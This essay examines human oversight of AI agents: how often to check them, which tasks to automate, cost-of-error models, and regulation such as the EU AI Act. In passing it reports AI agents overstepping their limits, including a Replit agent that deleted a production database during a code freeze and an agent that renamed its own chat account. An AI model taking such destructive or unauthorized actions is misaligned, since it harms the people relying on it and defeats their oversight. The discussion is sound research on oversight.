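The proposition also allows for checkers that are usually right. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that the real researchers named in fabricated references tend to be unusually prolific. A checker could treat a famous name as a warning sign, but it would also flag many real articles, because famous researchers write a lot.

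### Does the reference have to come from a person?

The paper's full title calls human judgement a "structural requirement" of autonomous AI systems. Proposition 1 does not establish this, because a person who reads only the record faces the same limit as a machine. *CheckIfExist* (2026) cites an analysis of papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, that found more than 100 fabricated citations in at least 53 papers. Three or more reviewers had approved each paper. They could have looked up the references, but evidently either did not check the fabricated ones or did not act on what they found.

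Journals also miss most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints containing references they could not match to any real work, and estimated that 85.3 percent of the fabricated references were still in the published versions.

A machine with a search tool can often supply what these readers lacked. For an audit in *The Lancet*, researchers built an automated system that checked 97.1 million references in biomedical articles, more than anyone could have looked up by hand. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 articles, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers citing a work that did not exist rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

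Smaller tools are less dependable. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which were fabricated or had other problems. RefChecker caught the most, 32 of the 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the bad ones. Badalova and Mayr therefore recommend that people check whatever the tools flag. These limits are practical, though, and come partly from incomplete databases and errors in reading references from PDF files.

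An outside source can also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of non-existent works have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. A person or machine that took such an entry as proof that the work exists would be relying on a copy of the original error.

Li and colleagues accept that machines can do routine checks. Their case for human judgement also depends on the premise that only people or institutions may authorize the purposes of a system that serves people. Suppose the council votes on whether to double the points for damp. The housing program's own record will be the same whether the motion passes or fails. A machine can retrieve the result from the minutes, but it cannot vote if only councillors may.

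Proposition 1 neither proves nor depends on this premise, which is about authority. The premise is partly built into the paper's definitions, which describe a system's "principal" as the person or institution authorized to set its goal. Someone who thinks machines should one day hold such authority could accept the whole proof and still reject the title's claim.

### How far apart checks can be

No algorithm can always tell in advance whether a system will keep its goal, so Li and colleagues ask how often to check it during the run. Let *p* be the lowest probability that a unit is correct, given that all the units before it were correct. The probability that *L* units in a row are correct is then at least *p*ᴸ. This holds even if errors are not independent, because each probability is already conditional on the earlier units being correct.

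Suppose the office wants this probability to be at least τ for each segment, meaning the stretch of work between two checks:

*p*ᴸ ≥ τ

*L* ln *p* ≥ ln τ

*L* ≤ ln τ / ln *p*

The inequality reverses in the last line because ln *p* is negative. The longest allowed segment, L∗, is the right-hand side rounded down to a whole number:

L∗ = ⌊ln τ / ln *p*⌋

With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the ratio is 13.5, so the system may complete 13 units between checks. The probability that all 13 are correct is at least 0.513, but for 14 units that lower bound falls to 0.488.

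The spacing is very sensitive to both *p* and τ. If the office wants τ = 0.9, it has to check every 2 units. If *p* rises to 0.99 and τ stays at 0.5, it can check every 68 units. The spacing grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, so better systems need fewer checks.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) had used the same formula to estimate how long a task a model can complete. The estimate assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that a single error ruins the task.

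### Eight checks or one

Li and colleagues apply the formula to a task of 100 units with *p* = 0.95. Checking at least every 13 units takes eight checks, including one at the end. They assume that each check corrects faulty work with probability *q* = 0.99 and never spoils correct work. The probability that a segment is still wrong after its check is then at most

(1 − 0.5133) × 0.01 ≈ 0.00487,

and the probability that this happens at any of the eight checks is at most

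1 − (1 − 0.00487)⁸ ≈ 3.83 percent.

With a single check at the end, the run is almost certain to contain an error by then, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is only about 0.006. The check fails with a probability of at most

(1 − 0.0059) × 0.01 ≈ 0.994 percent.

The two figures describe different events, so comparing them does not show that seven extra checks make the work nearly four times as risky. The first is the chance that at least one check leaves an error in place, even if a later check repairs it, and the second is the chance that the final result is wrong. Li and colleagues warn that these upper bounds alone cannot show which schedule works better.

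For a fairer comparison, suppose each check can also repair errors that earlier checks missed, again with probability 0.99. If *p* is exactly 0.95 and errors never correct themselves, a run with eight checks ends with an error about 0.37 percent of the time. That is lower than the 0.99 percent with one check, but the gain may not justify seven more checks.

Irreversible actions are a better reason to check along the way. In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. A check at the end of the run would have come too late. The check has to come immediately before the irreversible action, even if the previous check was only two units earlier.

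The other reason is that errors can become harder to repair as later work builds on them. The 0.994 percent figure assumes that a checker can repair 100 units as dependably as 13. If the final check corrected only 90 percent of faulty runs, about 10 percent of results would be wrong.

Repair also costs more when it comes late. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, consider the case where a system has to redo the whole segment whenever a check finds an error. If a check costs as much as *c* units of work, the expected cost of *n* units is

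(*n*/*L*) × (*L* + *c*) / *p*ᴸ

A task of *n* units that is checked every *L* units has *n*/*L* segments. Each attempt at a segment takes *L* + *c* units of work, where *c* is the work of one check. If each unit has probability *p* of being correct, a segment takes 1/*p*ᴸ attempts on average. For 100 units with *p* = 0.95 and *c* = 1, checking every 4 units takes about 153 units of work. Checking only at the end takes about 17,000, because only one run in 169 would be free of errors.

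In a test of the formula, GPT-6 Astra worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and got 4.9 percent of the steps wrong. When a check used as many resources as one step, checking every 4 steps used the fewest resources overall of the intervals tested. When a check used as many resources as four steps, checking every 8 steps used the fewest. The formula had predicted both results. L∗, the longest spacing that meets a reliability target, may therefore use more resources than a shorter one. However, a separate program checked these segments perfectly, which is rarely possible for tasks like writing a clear letter.

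People usually look for the first error and redo the work from there, so redoing everything is an extreme case. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled this process in *When Should Users Check?* and used the model to choose when to ask users for confirmation. In a study with 48 people supervising simulated agents, intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred them.

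People may fall well short of *q* = 0.99, though. In an earlier study of eight people, Zhou and colleagues found that participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of those trials involved hotel bookings where it was debatable what counted as an error.

### Estimating *p*

To estimate *p*, somebody has to know which units were correct, and finding that out may require the same outside reference as the checks. By the method used for the housing office's letters, 59 units without an error support a *p* of at least 0.95 with 95 percent confidence, and 299 support a *p* of at least 0.99. The units have to be a fair sample of the actual work, and the work before each of them has to be correct.

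Published time horizons may not give a reliable estimate of *p*. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute that the task would take a person. Its 80 percent horizon should then be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. This roughly fits METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not those for the best public models of May 2026, which had an 80 percent horizon of 1.5 hours and a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours.

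Suppose one unit of the office's work takes a person five minutes. If the risk is constant, the 12-hour figure gives *p* = 0.995 and the 1.5-hour figure gives *p* = 0.988. With τ = 0.9, the first allows 21 units between checks and the second only 8.

Ord later concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success rate against task length cannot establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and each group has its own constant risk of failure per minute. As tasks get longer, the overall success rate falls quickly at first, as agents fail more of the hard tasks, then slowly once they are failing nearly all of them. This curve suggests that risk declines during a task, even though it stays constant. A similar curve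 could arise even if the risk rose during each task.

Zhao also found that the same steps can be harder in a longer task. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. A *p* measured on short tests may therefore be too high for long runs, so the office should measure it in runs as long as the ones it plans.

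An average error rate can also hide weak steps. GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between points in the arithmetic chains. If the housing program is much worse at reading payslips than at anything else, a check right after that step is more useful than evenly spaced checks.

Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total and planted mistakes in the models' earlier answers. Models that answered directly then made more mistakes, but models that reasoned first did not. This does not affect *p*, which applies only when all earlier work is correct, but it makes a missed error more harmful.

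### Runs that recover

The guarantee *p*ᴸ requires every unit to be correct, but a run with an error can still succeed if a later step makes up for it. The true success rate may therefore be higher than *p*ᴸ. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs with errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0 percent of the runs where they recovered from every error and in 20.6 percent of those where they recovered from none. Some of that difference may arise because errors are easier to recover from in easy tasks.

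Full recovery is still uncommon in tests designed to measure it. In *SecondChance* (2026), the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, fully recovered in 16 percent of cases on its own and in 27 percent with a repair plan. Models often corrected the error itself without fully recovering. The benchmark includes 15 starting points from which recovery is provably impossible and 57 for which nobody knows a solution, so the rates for fixable errors are higher.

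Agents do better when something alerts them. In the survival game *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit error messages, sometimes by retrying until a command worked. They had more trouble with multi-stage preparations that no message prompted.

But agents also ignore evidence they already have. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it.

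In one run outside this sample, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Proposition 1 does not apply to a case like this, because the evidence of the mistake was on the screen and a more careful reader of the same record could have caught it.

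Those figures come only from failures, so they do not show how often agents ignore evidence in general. They do suggest looking for unused evidence before obtaining an outside reference. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding an independent critic raised average accuracy on two benchmarks by 3.9 to 9.5 percentage points and increased cost by at most 25 percent.

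An error can be hard to undo even after it is caught. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

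## Deciding which tasks to automate

Checking a program's work is of limited use if the office should not have given it the task. Engineers divided work between people and machines long before modern AI, usually by asking which does each task better.

### Who does it better?

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control with a list of 11 things that either people or machines do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reports that researchers who study how to divide work between people and machines still usually start from this list. People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at applying force quickly and precisely,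 doing routine work, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. Designers who followed the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

Several items on the list are now out of date. Computers store more than anyone can remember, and machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning. The report had warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. In 1962 Fitts went further and called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He reasoned that if we understood how a person performs a function, we could build a machine to perform it, so failing to build one shows only that we don't yet understand the psychology of that function. On that view, every item on the human side of the list is a practical limit on machines.

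Newer lists also fail to distinguish between tasks that a better model might do and tasks for which the necessary information is missing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can't Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings* describes an insurance program that could not tell whether a patient was taking an anti-nausea drug because of chemotherapy or morning sickness, and attributes the failure to AI not understanding context. A better model might work out the reason from the rest of the medical file, but if the file contains only the prescription, a human underwriter can't tell either.

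Researchers still rate tasks by capability. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) uses language models to rate how much of each occupational task an AI agent available in October 2026 could do. Fixing the date avoids the problem of outdated lists, but a high rating doesn't mean an employer could tell whether the agent did the work properly.

De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list as a simple description of what designers do, which is to automate the tasks that machines do better than people. Critics object that automating one part of a job changes the rest of it, and that the list leaves out safety, social values and tasks that people and machines can do equally well. The list also treats judgement purely as an ability and doesn't cover who has the authority to decide.

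### Stages and tiers

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed choosing a level of automation separately for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. At level 1 of their ten-level scale, the person gets no help; at level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves; and at level 10, it acts without regard to the person. The housing program could read forms and add up points at a high level of automation but send offers only after a person approves them (level 5).

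"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. It recommends choosing how far to automate each stage by looking first at the effects on the people involved, such as their workload and skills, and then at the system's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions. These considerations cover much of what is missing from Fitts's list of what humans and machines each do better. But the third stage selects among options by some criterion, and none of the four stages includes choosing that criterion.

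Li and colleagues include the choice of whether to automate a task in their classification of tasks. They grade each task as high, medium or low on four dimensions: how easily someone can verify the output, how long or irreversible the work is, how much people disagree about the goal, and how much accountability the decision requires. Typical combinations of grades form five tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Main form of oversight |
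|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Checking proofs, settling accounts | Review the specification and the checker in advance |
| 2. Statistically auditable | Classification, screening for risk | Audit samples and monitor continuously |
| 3. Long and open-ended | Driving, long-running software agents | Check at intervals and before irreversible actions |
| 4. Goal-generating | Policy goals, research agendas | Authorized people set the goals, with AI as an adviser |
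| 5. Requiring a final sign-off | Court decisions, medical approval | An accountable person signs where the rules require it |

One job can belong to several tiers. When an AI agent writes software, for example, a computer can verify that the code compiles (tier 1), but people can test only a sample of its behaviour (tier 2). If the customer has not decided what the software is for, part of the job is in tier 4.

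Li and colleagues acknowledge that their grades are qualitative and that they leave open whether the authorized standard is legitimate. Their second dimension combines two different problems. A thousand harmless edits and a single eviction order could both get a high grade, though only the eviction order needs approval before it takes effect. None of the four dimensions measures how well the machine or a person would do the task.

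### Five questions

The limits discussed so far suggest five questions to ask about each task.

- Is the standard of success settled?
- Can someone check the result, and against what?
- Are the conditions of use bounded?
- Can people undo an error?
- Who must answer for the outcome?

Two cities can run the same kind of service by different standards. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Street-Level AI* that homelessness services in the United States currently prioritise the most vulnerable households, whereas medical triage often favours the patients who would benefit most. They also describe an earlier experiment in which 458 people decided which of two households should get long-term support. Some favoured the household at greater risk of becoming homeless again, and others the one at lower risk.

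Pokharel and colleagues also had two small language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, rank real households in St. Louis by vulnerability. When the same model ranked the same households twice, the correlation between its rankings was 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical order. Today's best models would probably be more consistent. But even a consistent model's ranking can be judged correct only after someone has decided whether to put the most vulnerable households first or those that would benefit most.

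Even when the standard is settled, someone has to check the results against it, and a second AI model's approval may not be enough. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies systems in which one model writes answers and another scores them, sending back any that score too low. The second model might approve an answer that takes a figure from the wrong year. Allowing more attempts gets more answers approved, but the additional approved answers may be wrong.

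Cho and Sun therefore have experts judge a sample of the answers that the system would release. They use these judgements to choose a passing score and number of attempts that keep the error rate among released answers within a limit. In a test with questions about financial reports and a limit of 5 percent, the share of answers the system could release without review rose from 2.5 to 24 percent as the experts judged more answers. About 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that accepted answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3 percent of answers.

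Neither AI model changed during this test, so the increase came entirely from better evidence. But the guarantee applies only if future questions come from the same source as the test questions and nobody updates the models. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, similarly treats a system as "unproven" on any type of task it has never done, however capable it is elsewhere, and allows it more autonomy only on the basis of its record on that type of task.

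Whether people can undo an error often depends on where the machine's task ends. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. A program can do the first of each pair by itself and wait for approval before the second. Undoing an error also depends on catching it in time. If a program wrongly removes an applicant from a housing waiting list, a clerk can restore the entry in seconds, but another family may already be living in the flat.

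Someone must also be accountable for the outcome of an automated task. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but Li and colleagues report that a tribunal rejected this argument. The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential public assistance. The obligations for these systems, including human oversight, apply from 2 December 2027, according to *AllotNet* (2026). They would probably cover an EU housing office's program, however accurate it was.

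### The housing office, step by step

Checking documents involves both comparing the income on a payslip with the income on the form and detecting forged payslips. The program is a good choice for the comparison because the standard is clear, the office can limit the program to printed payslips and audit a sample, and applicants can usually undo a mistake if they get the chance to correct it. But a forged payslip may look exactly like a genuine one, so the program or a clerk needs a record from the employer or the tax office to detect it.

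Ranking also has several parts. Once the council has set the points, a program can add them up and sort the applicants. The office can have that part formally verified, so no clerk needs to redo the sums. Deciding what should earn points is a different task, as Los Angeles found.

Housing services in one area asked homeless people 35 questions and gave them a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. Those who scored 8 or more joined a queue for supportive housing, ordered by score. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers and the community later found that white people tended to score higher than others and that the score did not measure vulnerability accurately. The housing authority revised the questions and now uses the score to decide who is eligible, but no longer to order the queue. A program could have sorted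 the original queue without error, but the scores would still have been inaccurate.

According to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), communities set different cut-off scores, and the staff who discuss a case may decide that someone's score doesn't reflect their true situation. The office's program could flag unusual applications, such as the one from the boat, but a person with the authority to interpret the rules should decide them.

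Matching applicants to flats is only partly a technical task. A program can easily make sure that no flat goes to two households, but someone has to choose the goal it optimises. Johnston and colleagues showed 13 Los Angeles policymakers two AI matching policies. One equalised the rates at which racial groups received supportive housing, and the other equalised the rates at which they successfully left homelessness. Earlier research had found that a single policy is very unlikely to achieve both. The policymakers were open to an AI tool that worked alongside people, but they did not agree on its design. In the housing office, the council should choose the goal, the program can propose matches, and a clerk should confirm each one before anyone signs a lease, because undoing a match later could mean evicting a family.

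A program can draft letters, since a bad draft does no harm until someone sends it. A simple script can check names and deadlines against the database, while clerks judge the clarity of a sample. A rejection letter needs more care because it may start the appeal period, and an official should be ready to defend the decision.

### What a mistake costs

When a task has a settled standard, the office can compare the program with a clerk by what each case costs on average, including the harm from mistakes. Let *c* be the cost of running the program and checking its result, *e* its error rate, *d* the chance that the check catches an error, *r* the cost of repairing an error that the check catches, and *h* the harm from one that it misses. The average cost per case is then

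cost = *c* + *e*[*d*·*r* + (1 − *d*)·*h*]

Suppose the program costs 0.10 euros per case and the check 2 euros, so *c* = 2.1. The program makes a mistake in 2 percent of cases. Repairing one costs 5 euros, and missing one does 5,000 euros' worth of harm. If the check catches 90 percent of errors, the cost is

2.1 + 0.02 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5,000) ≈ 12 euros.

If the check catches only 10 percent of the program's errors, the cost is about 92 euros per case. A clerk costs 10 euros per case and makes mistakes in 1 percent of cases. If nobody checks the clerk's work and each mistake costs 5,000 euros, the total is 10 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 60 euros per case. The program is therefore cheaper if the check catches more than about 42 percent of its errors, even though it makes twice as many as the clerk.

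This comparison favours the program because only the program's work gets checked. If the clerk's work gets the same 2-euro check, the program is cheaper only if the check catches more than about 80 percent of errors. At 90 percent, the program costs about 12 euros and the clerk about 17. The result depends heavily on *d*, and the office has to measure it because people who check a machine's work may catch far fewer errors than the office expects.

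Checking more thoroughly can help. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a related model in which the chance of catching an error depends on the effort *s* that goes into the check. A common form is

*d* = 1 − e^(−α*s*),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and α measures how good the checker is at finding and correcting errors. If a 2-euro check catches 90 percent of errors, a 4-euro check catches 99 percent, and the total cost falls from about 12 euros to 5.20. A 6-euro check catches 99.9 percent but raises the total to 6.30. If the checker lacks the information needed to recognise an error, α is zero, and spending more time on the same documents is useless.

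The office may not need to check every case when mistakes do little harm. If a check costs the original 2 euros and has a 90 percent chance of catching an error, checking costs more than it saves when a missed error does less than about 116 euros' worth of harm. A typo in a reminder probably does less harm than that, but a wrongly rejected application does more.

The average harm a program does doesn't show who bears it, so two programs with the same average could treat groups very differently. The office saves the clerk's wages, while applicants suffer from the mistakes, which may fall mostly on one group. *AllotNet* notes that in Togo, 53 percent of women own a phone compared with 79 percent of men, so a program that selects people for aid by their phone data would miss more women from the start.

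### What the formula takes for granted

The council cannot use this formula to decide who should set the ranking criteria, because the formula relies on a measure of harm that depends on those criteria. Suppose one rule gives the next flat to the applicant who has waited eight years, and another gives it to the applicant in the damp bedroom. Choosing the applicant in the damp bedroom is a harmful error under the first rule but the right decision under the second. The formula therefore attributes less harm to each rule when that rule's own standard determines what counts as an error.

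The council would still be setting the ranking criteria if it put a price on every outcome, such as 20 euros for each night that a child sleeps in a damp room and 5 euros for each additional month on the waiting list. The program could then calculate which rule costs least, but it would be using prices that the council chose. If the program chose the prices instead, a low total would not show that it had chosen them well.

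### The cost of keeping people

Keeping people on tasks that machines do better can also cause harm. In the example above, an unchecked clerk who handles 3,000 applications makes about 30 errors that nobody catches. The program makes 60, but a check that catches 90 percent of them leaves 6. If the office keeps the unchecked clerk because a human decision feels safer, about 24 more households suffer from a mistake.

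Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so a rule that only people may drive would probably cause many injuries.

*HAIF* restricts the use of AI for tasks that are hard to verify and have serious consequences. This seems prudent, but the framework doesn't account for how often people get those tasks wrong, and their work may be just as hard to verify. Adding a person to a good system also doesn't always improve it. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two alone.

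There can still be good reasons to keep a person on a task that a machine does better, such as giving applicants someone who can explain a decision and change it. But if keeping a person means 24 more households suffer from a mistake, the council should know this when it decides, and should consider whether an official who hears appeals could provide the same benefit with less harm.

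## Designing the human part

If the council keeps a person on a task, it must still decide what that person is there to do. A clerk can find out things the program cannot, and an official can answer for a decision. An applicant may need to take part because they work out what they want as they look at flats. The office has to provide what each role depends on.

| Role | What the person adds | What the office has to provide |
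|---|---|---|
| Making enquiries | Information from outside the program's record | Access to applicants, employers and registers |
| Checking results | A second judgement | Evidence that the program did not produce, and time to read it |
| Authorizing rules | A standard that binds the participants | The power to refuse, and a proposal short enough to understand |
| Stepping in | A correction before harm occurs | A warning, time to react and a control that works |
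| Answering for decisions | Reasons and a remedy | The grounds for each decision, and the power to change it |

People often use "human in the loop" for all of these roles. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that the phrase makes a system sound safe without explaining what the person does.

### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a clearer distinction between two kinds of human involvement. A person's involvement is constitutive if the system cannot produce its output without them, and corrective if the system produces its output by default but the person can prevent or change it. They compare constitutive involvement to a gate and corrective involvement to a switch.

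If the housing program drafts offers and sends each one only after a clerk approves it, her involvement is constitutive. If the program sends every offer at five o'clock unless she objects, her involvement is corrective. These arrangements are levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, but when the clerk is ill, the first sends no offers and the second sends all of them.

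A person can correct an automated system by intervening while it runs, reviewing its work afterwards, or setting limits in advance. A self-driving car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, but somebody can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. A council has similar influence when it sets the points used to allocate housing and revises them after seeing the results.

Baum and Laux argue that oversight is a corrective role, in which the overseer must have the preparation and the means to step in and substantially reduce the risks. A clerk who must approve every letter but doesn't read them is not overseeing the process. Someone responsible for sending the letters out on time may also be reluctant to stop them, so Baum and Laux suggest that a second person, outside the daily work, review the overall pattern of decisions.

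Which arrangement is safer depends on whether a delay or a wrong action would do more harm. Requiring human approval suits an eviction order, because a delay usually does less harm than a wrongful eviction. It would be dangerous for emergency braking, where the car cannot wait.

### People as oracles

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify these arrangements using the oracle machine, which Turing introduced in 1939. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. The theory does not specify how the source, called an oracle, finds its answers. In Chiodo and colleagues' version, the oracle is a person. They count a question as real only if different answers can lead to different possible outputs, leaving aside the option of stopping the machine.

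They distinguish three arrangements, illustrated here by a program that plans a car journey.

- **Trivial monitoring:** The program asks no real questions, and the person can only let it continue or stop it. The driver accepts or rejects a single route.
- **Endpoint action:** The program asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the output. The driver chooses from a list of routes.
- **Involved interaction:** The program asks several real questions, perhaps without a fixed limit. The driver and the program work out the destination, the timing and the stops together.

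In computability theory, endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, which allows one question whose answer is final. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, which allows further questions and computation after each answer.

The number of questions can matter to people even when it makes no difference to the theory. A program could replace 20 fixed yes-or-no questions with a single choice from a list of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, routes, but no driver would read a list that long.

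Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the person more influence and each question reveals something about what the program is doing. But the formalism takes the person's answers as given, so it shows how much a person can affect the output but not whether they improve it. An oracle extends what a machine can do only if it supplies something the machine lacks, such as a fact from a phone call or a decision that only the council may make.

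Failures can be sorted into five categories: the machine, the person, the interface between them, the workflow, and outside circumstances. A single accident can involve all five. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, the first recorded death of this kind. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, but had been given nothing to do for 19 minutes.

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, because nobody had programmed it to recognise a jaywalker. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but did not warn the employee until 0.2 seconds before, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The employee had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone.

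Chiodo and colleagues report that criminal and civil liability fell on the employee, and they also blame the company's poor safety culture. They warn against using people as a "moral crumple zone", meaning someone who absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

They also describe a trade-off. A long exchange between person and program leaves a record of questions and answers that helps explain the result, but makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. They call this trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong, since an investigator can sometimes rerun the program with one answer changed and see whether the mistake disappears.

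### What the operator can know

Even an attentive operator would have had almost no use for a warning 0.2 seconds before impact. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, use epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, to show how a design can make supervision impossible. In this logic, an operator knows something only if it is true in every situation consistent with her information. If the brake-fluid warning light stays off both when the fluid is sufficient and when the light is broken, a driver who sees no light does not know that the fluid is sufficient.

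Moses and Shamo require an operator's knowledge to be sound, meaning that her conclusions are true, and adequate, meaning that she recognises every unacceptable state of the system. Their result implies that her knowledge cannot be both if an acceptable state and an unacceptable one give her exactly the same information. Like a checker that reads only a system's own record, she will reach the same conclusion in both states and be wrong in one. Training cannot fix this, so the designer has to give her information that distinguishes the two states.

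The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator entered the treatment data and then edited it so quickly that the machine did not register the change. The screen showed the new values and indicated that the machine was ready, but the machine delivered the dose according to the old ones. The operator could not have known, because the screen would have looked the same if the machine had accepted the edit.

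Moses and Shamo propose an indicator that shows "ready" only once the machine has processed the new values. They prove that this makes satisfactory knowledge possible in their model. But the model assumes that the operator reads the display correctly and draws the relevant conclusions at once, while real operators sometimes overlook things on the screen.

The housing office could easily repeat the mistake. If an official sees only an applicant's name, points and proposed flat, she cannot tell an offer based on a misread payslip from a sound one. Showing her the payslip next to the income the program read from it might help her catch the error, but telling her to be more careful will not.

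### Meaningful human control

People can also have good information and still control very little. In 2013 the British organisation Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over attacks by autonomous weapons (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024, *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*). A soldier who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him does not have control in this sense. Many governments welcomed the phrase, partly because it did not require them to agree on what "autonomous" means, but it left engineers without a definition to work from.

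Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for such control. One, the tracking condition, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their example is a program that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on the test photographs but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A housing model that learned to recognise the harbour district instead of damp would also fail this condition, because the council's reason for awarding points is the damp.

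The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes but is still responsible because they earlier chose to drink. Similarly, an official who bought a housing program without finding out what it could do may be responsible for its mistake.

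Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system or approve each decision. A highly autonomous system can therefore be under meaningful human control, and having a person at every step does not guarantee that control. But the conditions are demanding. A general who deploys an autonomous weapon would have to understand how accurate it is, whether it can comply with the laws of war on that battlefield, and whether the enemy could take it over.

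Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons the system should track, and accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends. For example, a housing program could track a council's wish to keep poor families out of certain districts. The conditions also don't specify how often a system must respond correctly, so an office that adopts them still needs evidence that its system is reliable.

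### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Under the article, overseers should also be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it.

The EU has postponed these obligations to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to set out how developers can comply. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports.

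An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux point out that a clerk who approves everything might satisfy the wording of Article 22, whereas Article 14 requires someone who can actually oversee the system. Wilson and colleagues worry that organisations will mention a nominal human to avoid the older rule, leaving applicants with fewer rights. The EU's highest court has made the rule harder to avoid by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even if a bank later decides on the loan.

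It is difficult to test whether a person oversees a system "effectively". Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough", and that oversight depends on the person and the setting as well as the technology.

### The ironies of automation

Laws that require human oversight depend on people being able to provide it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is often the hardest part. The operator then has to take over when something goes wrong, without the daily practice that automation has taken away.

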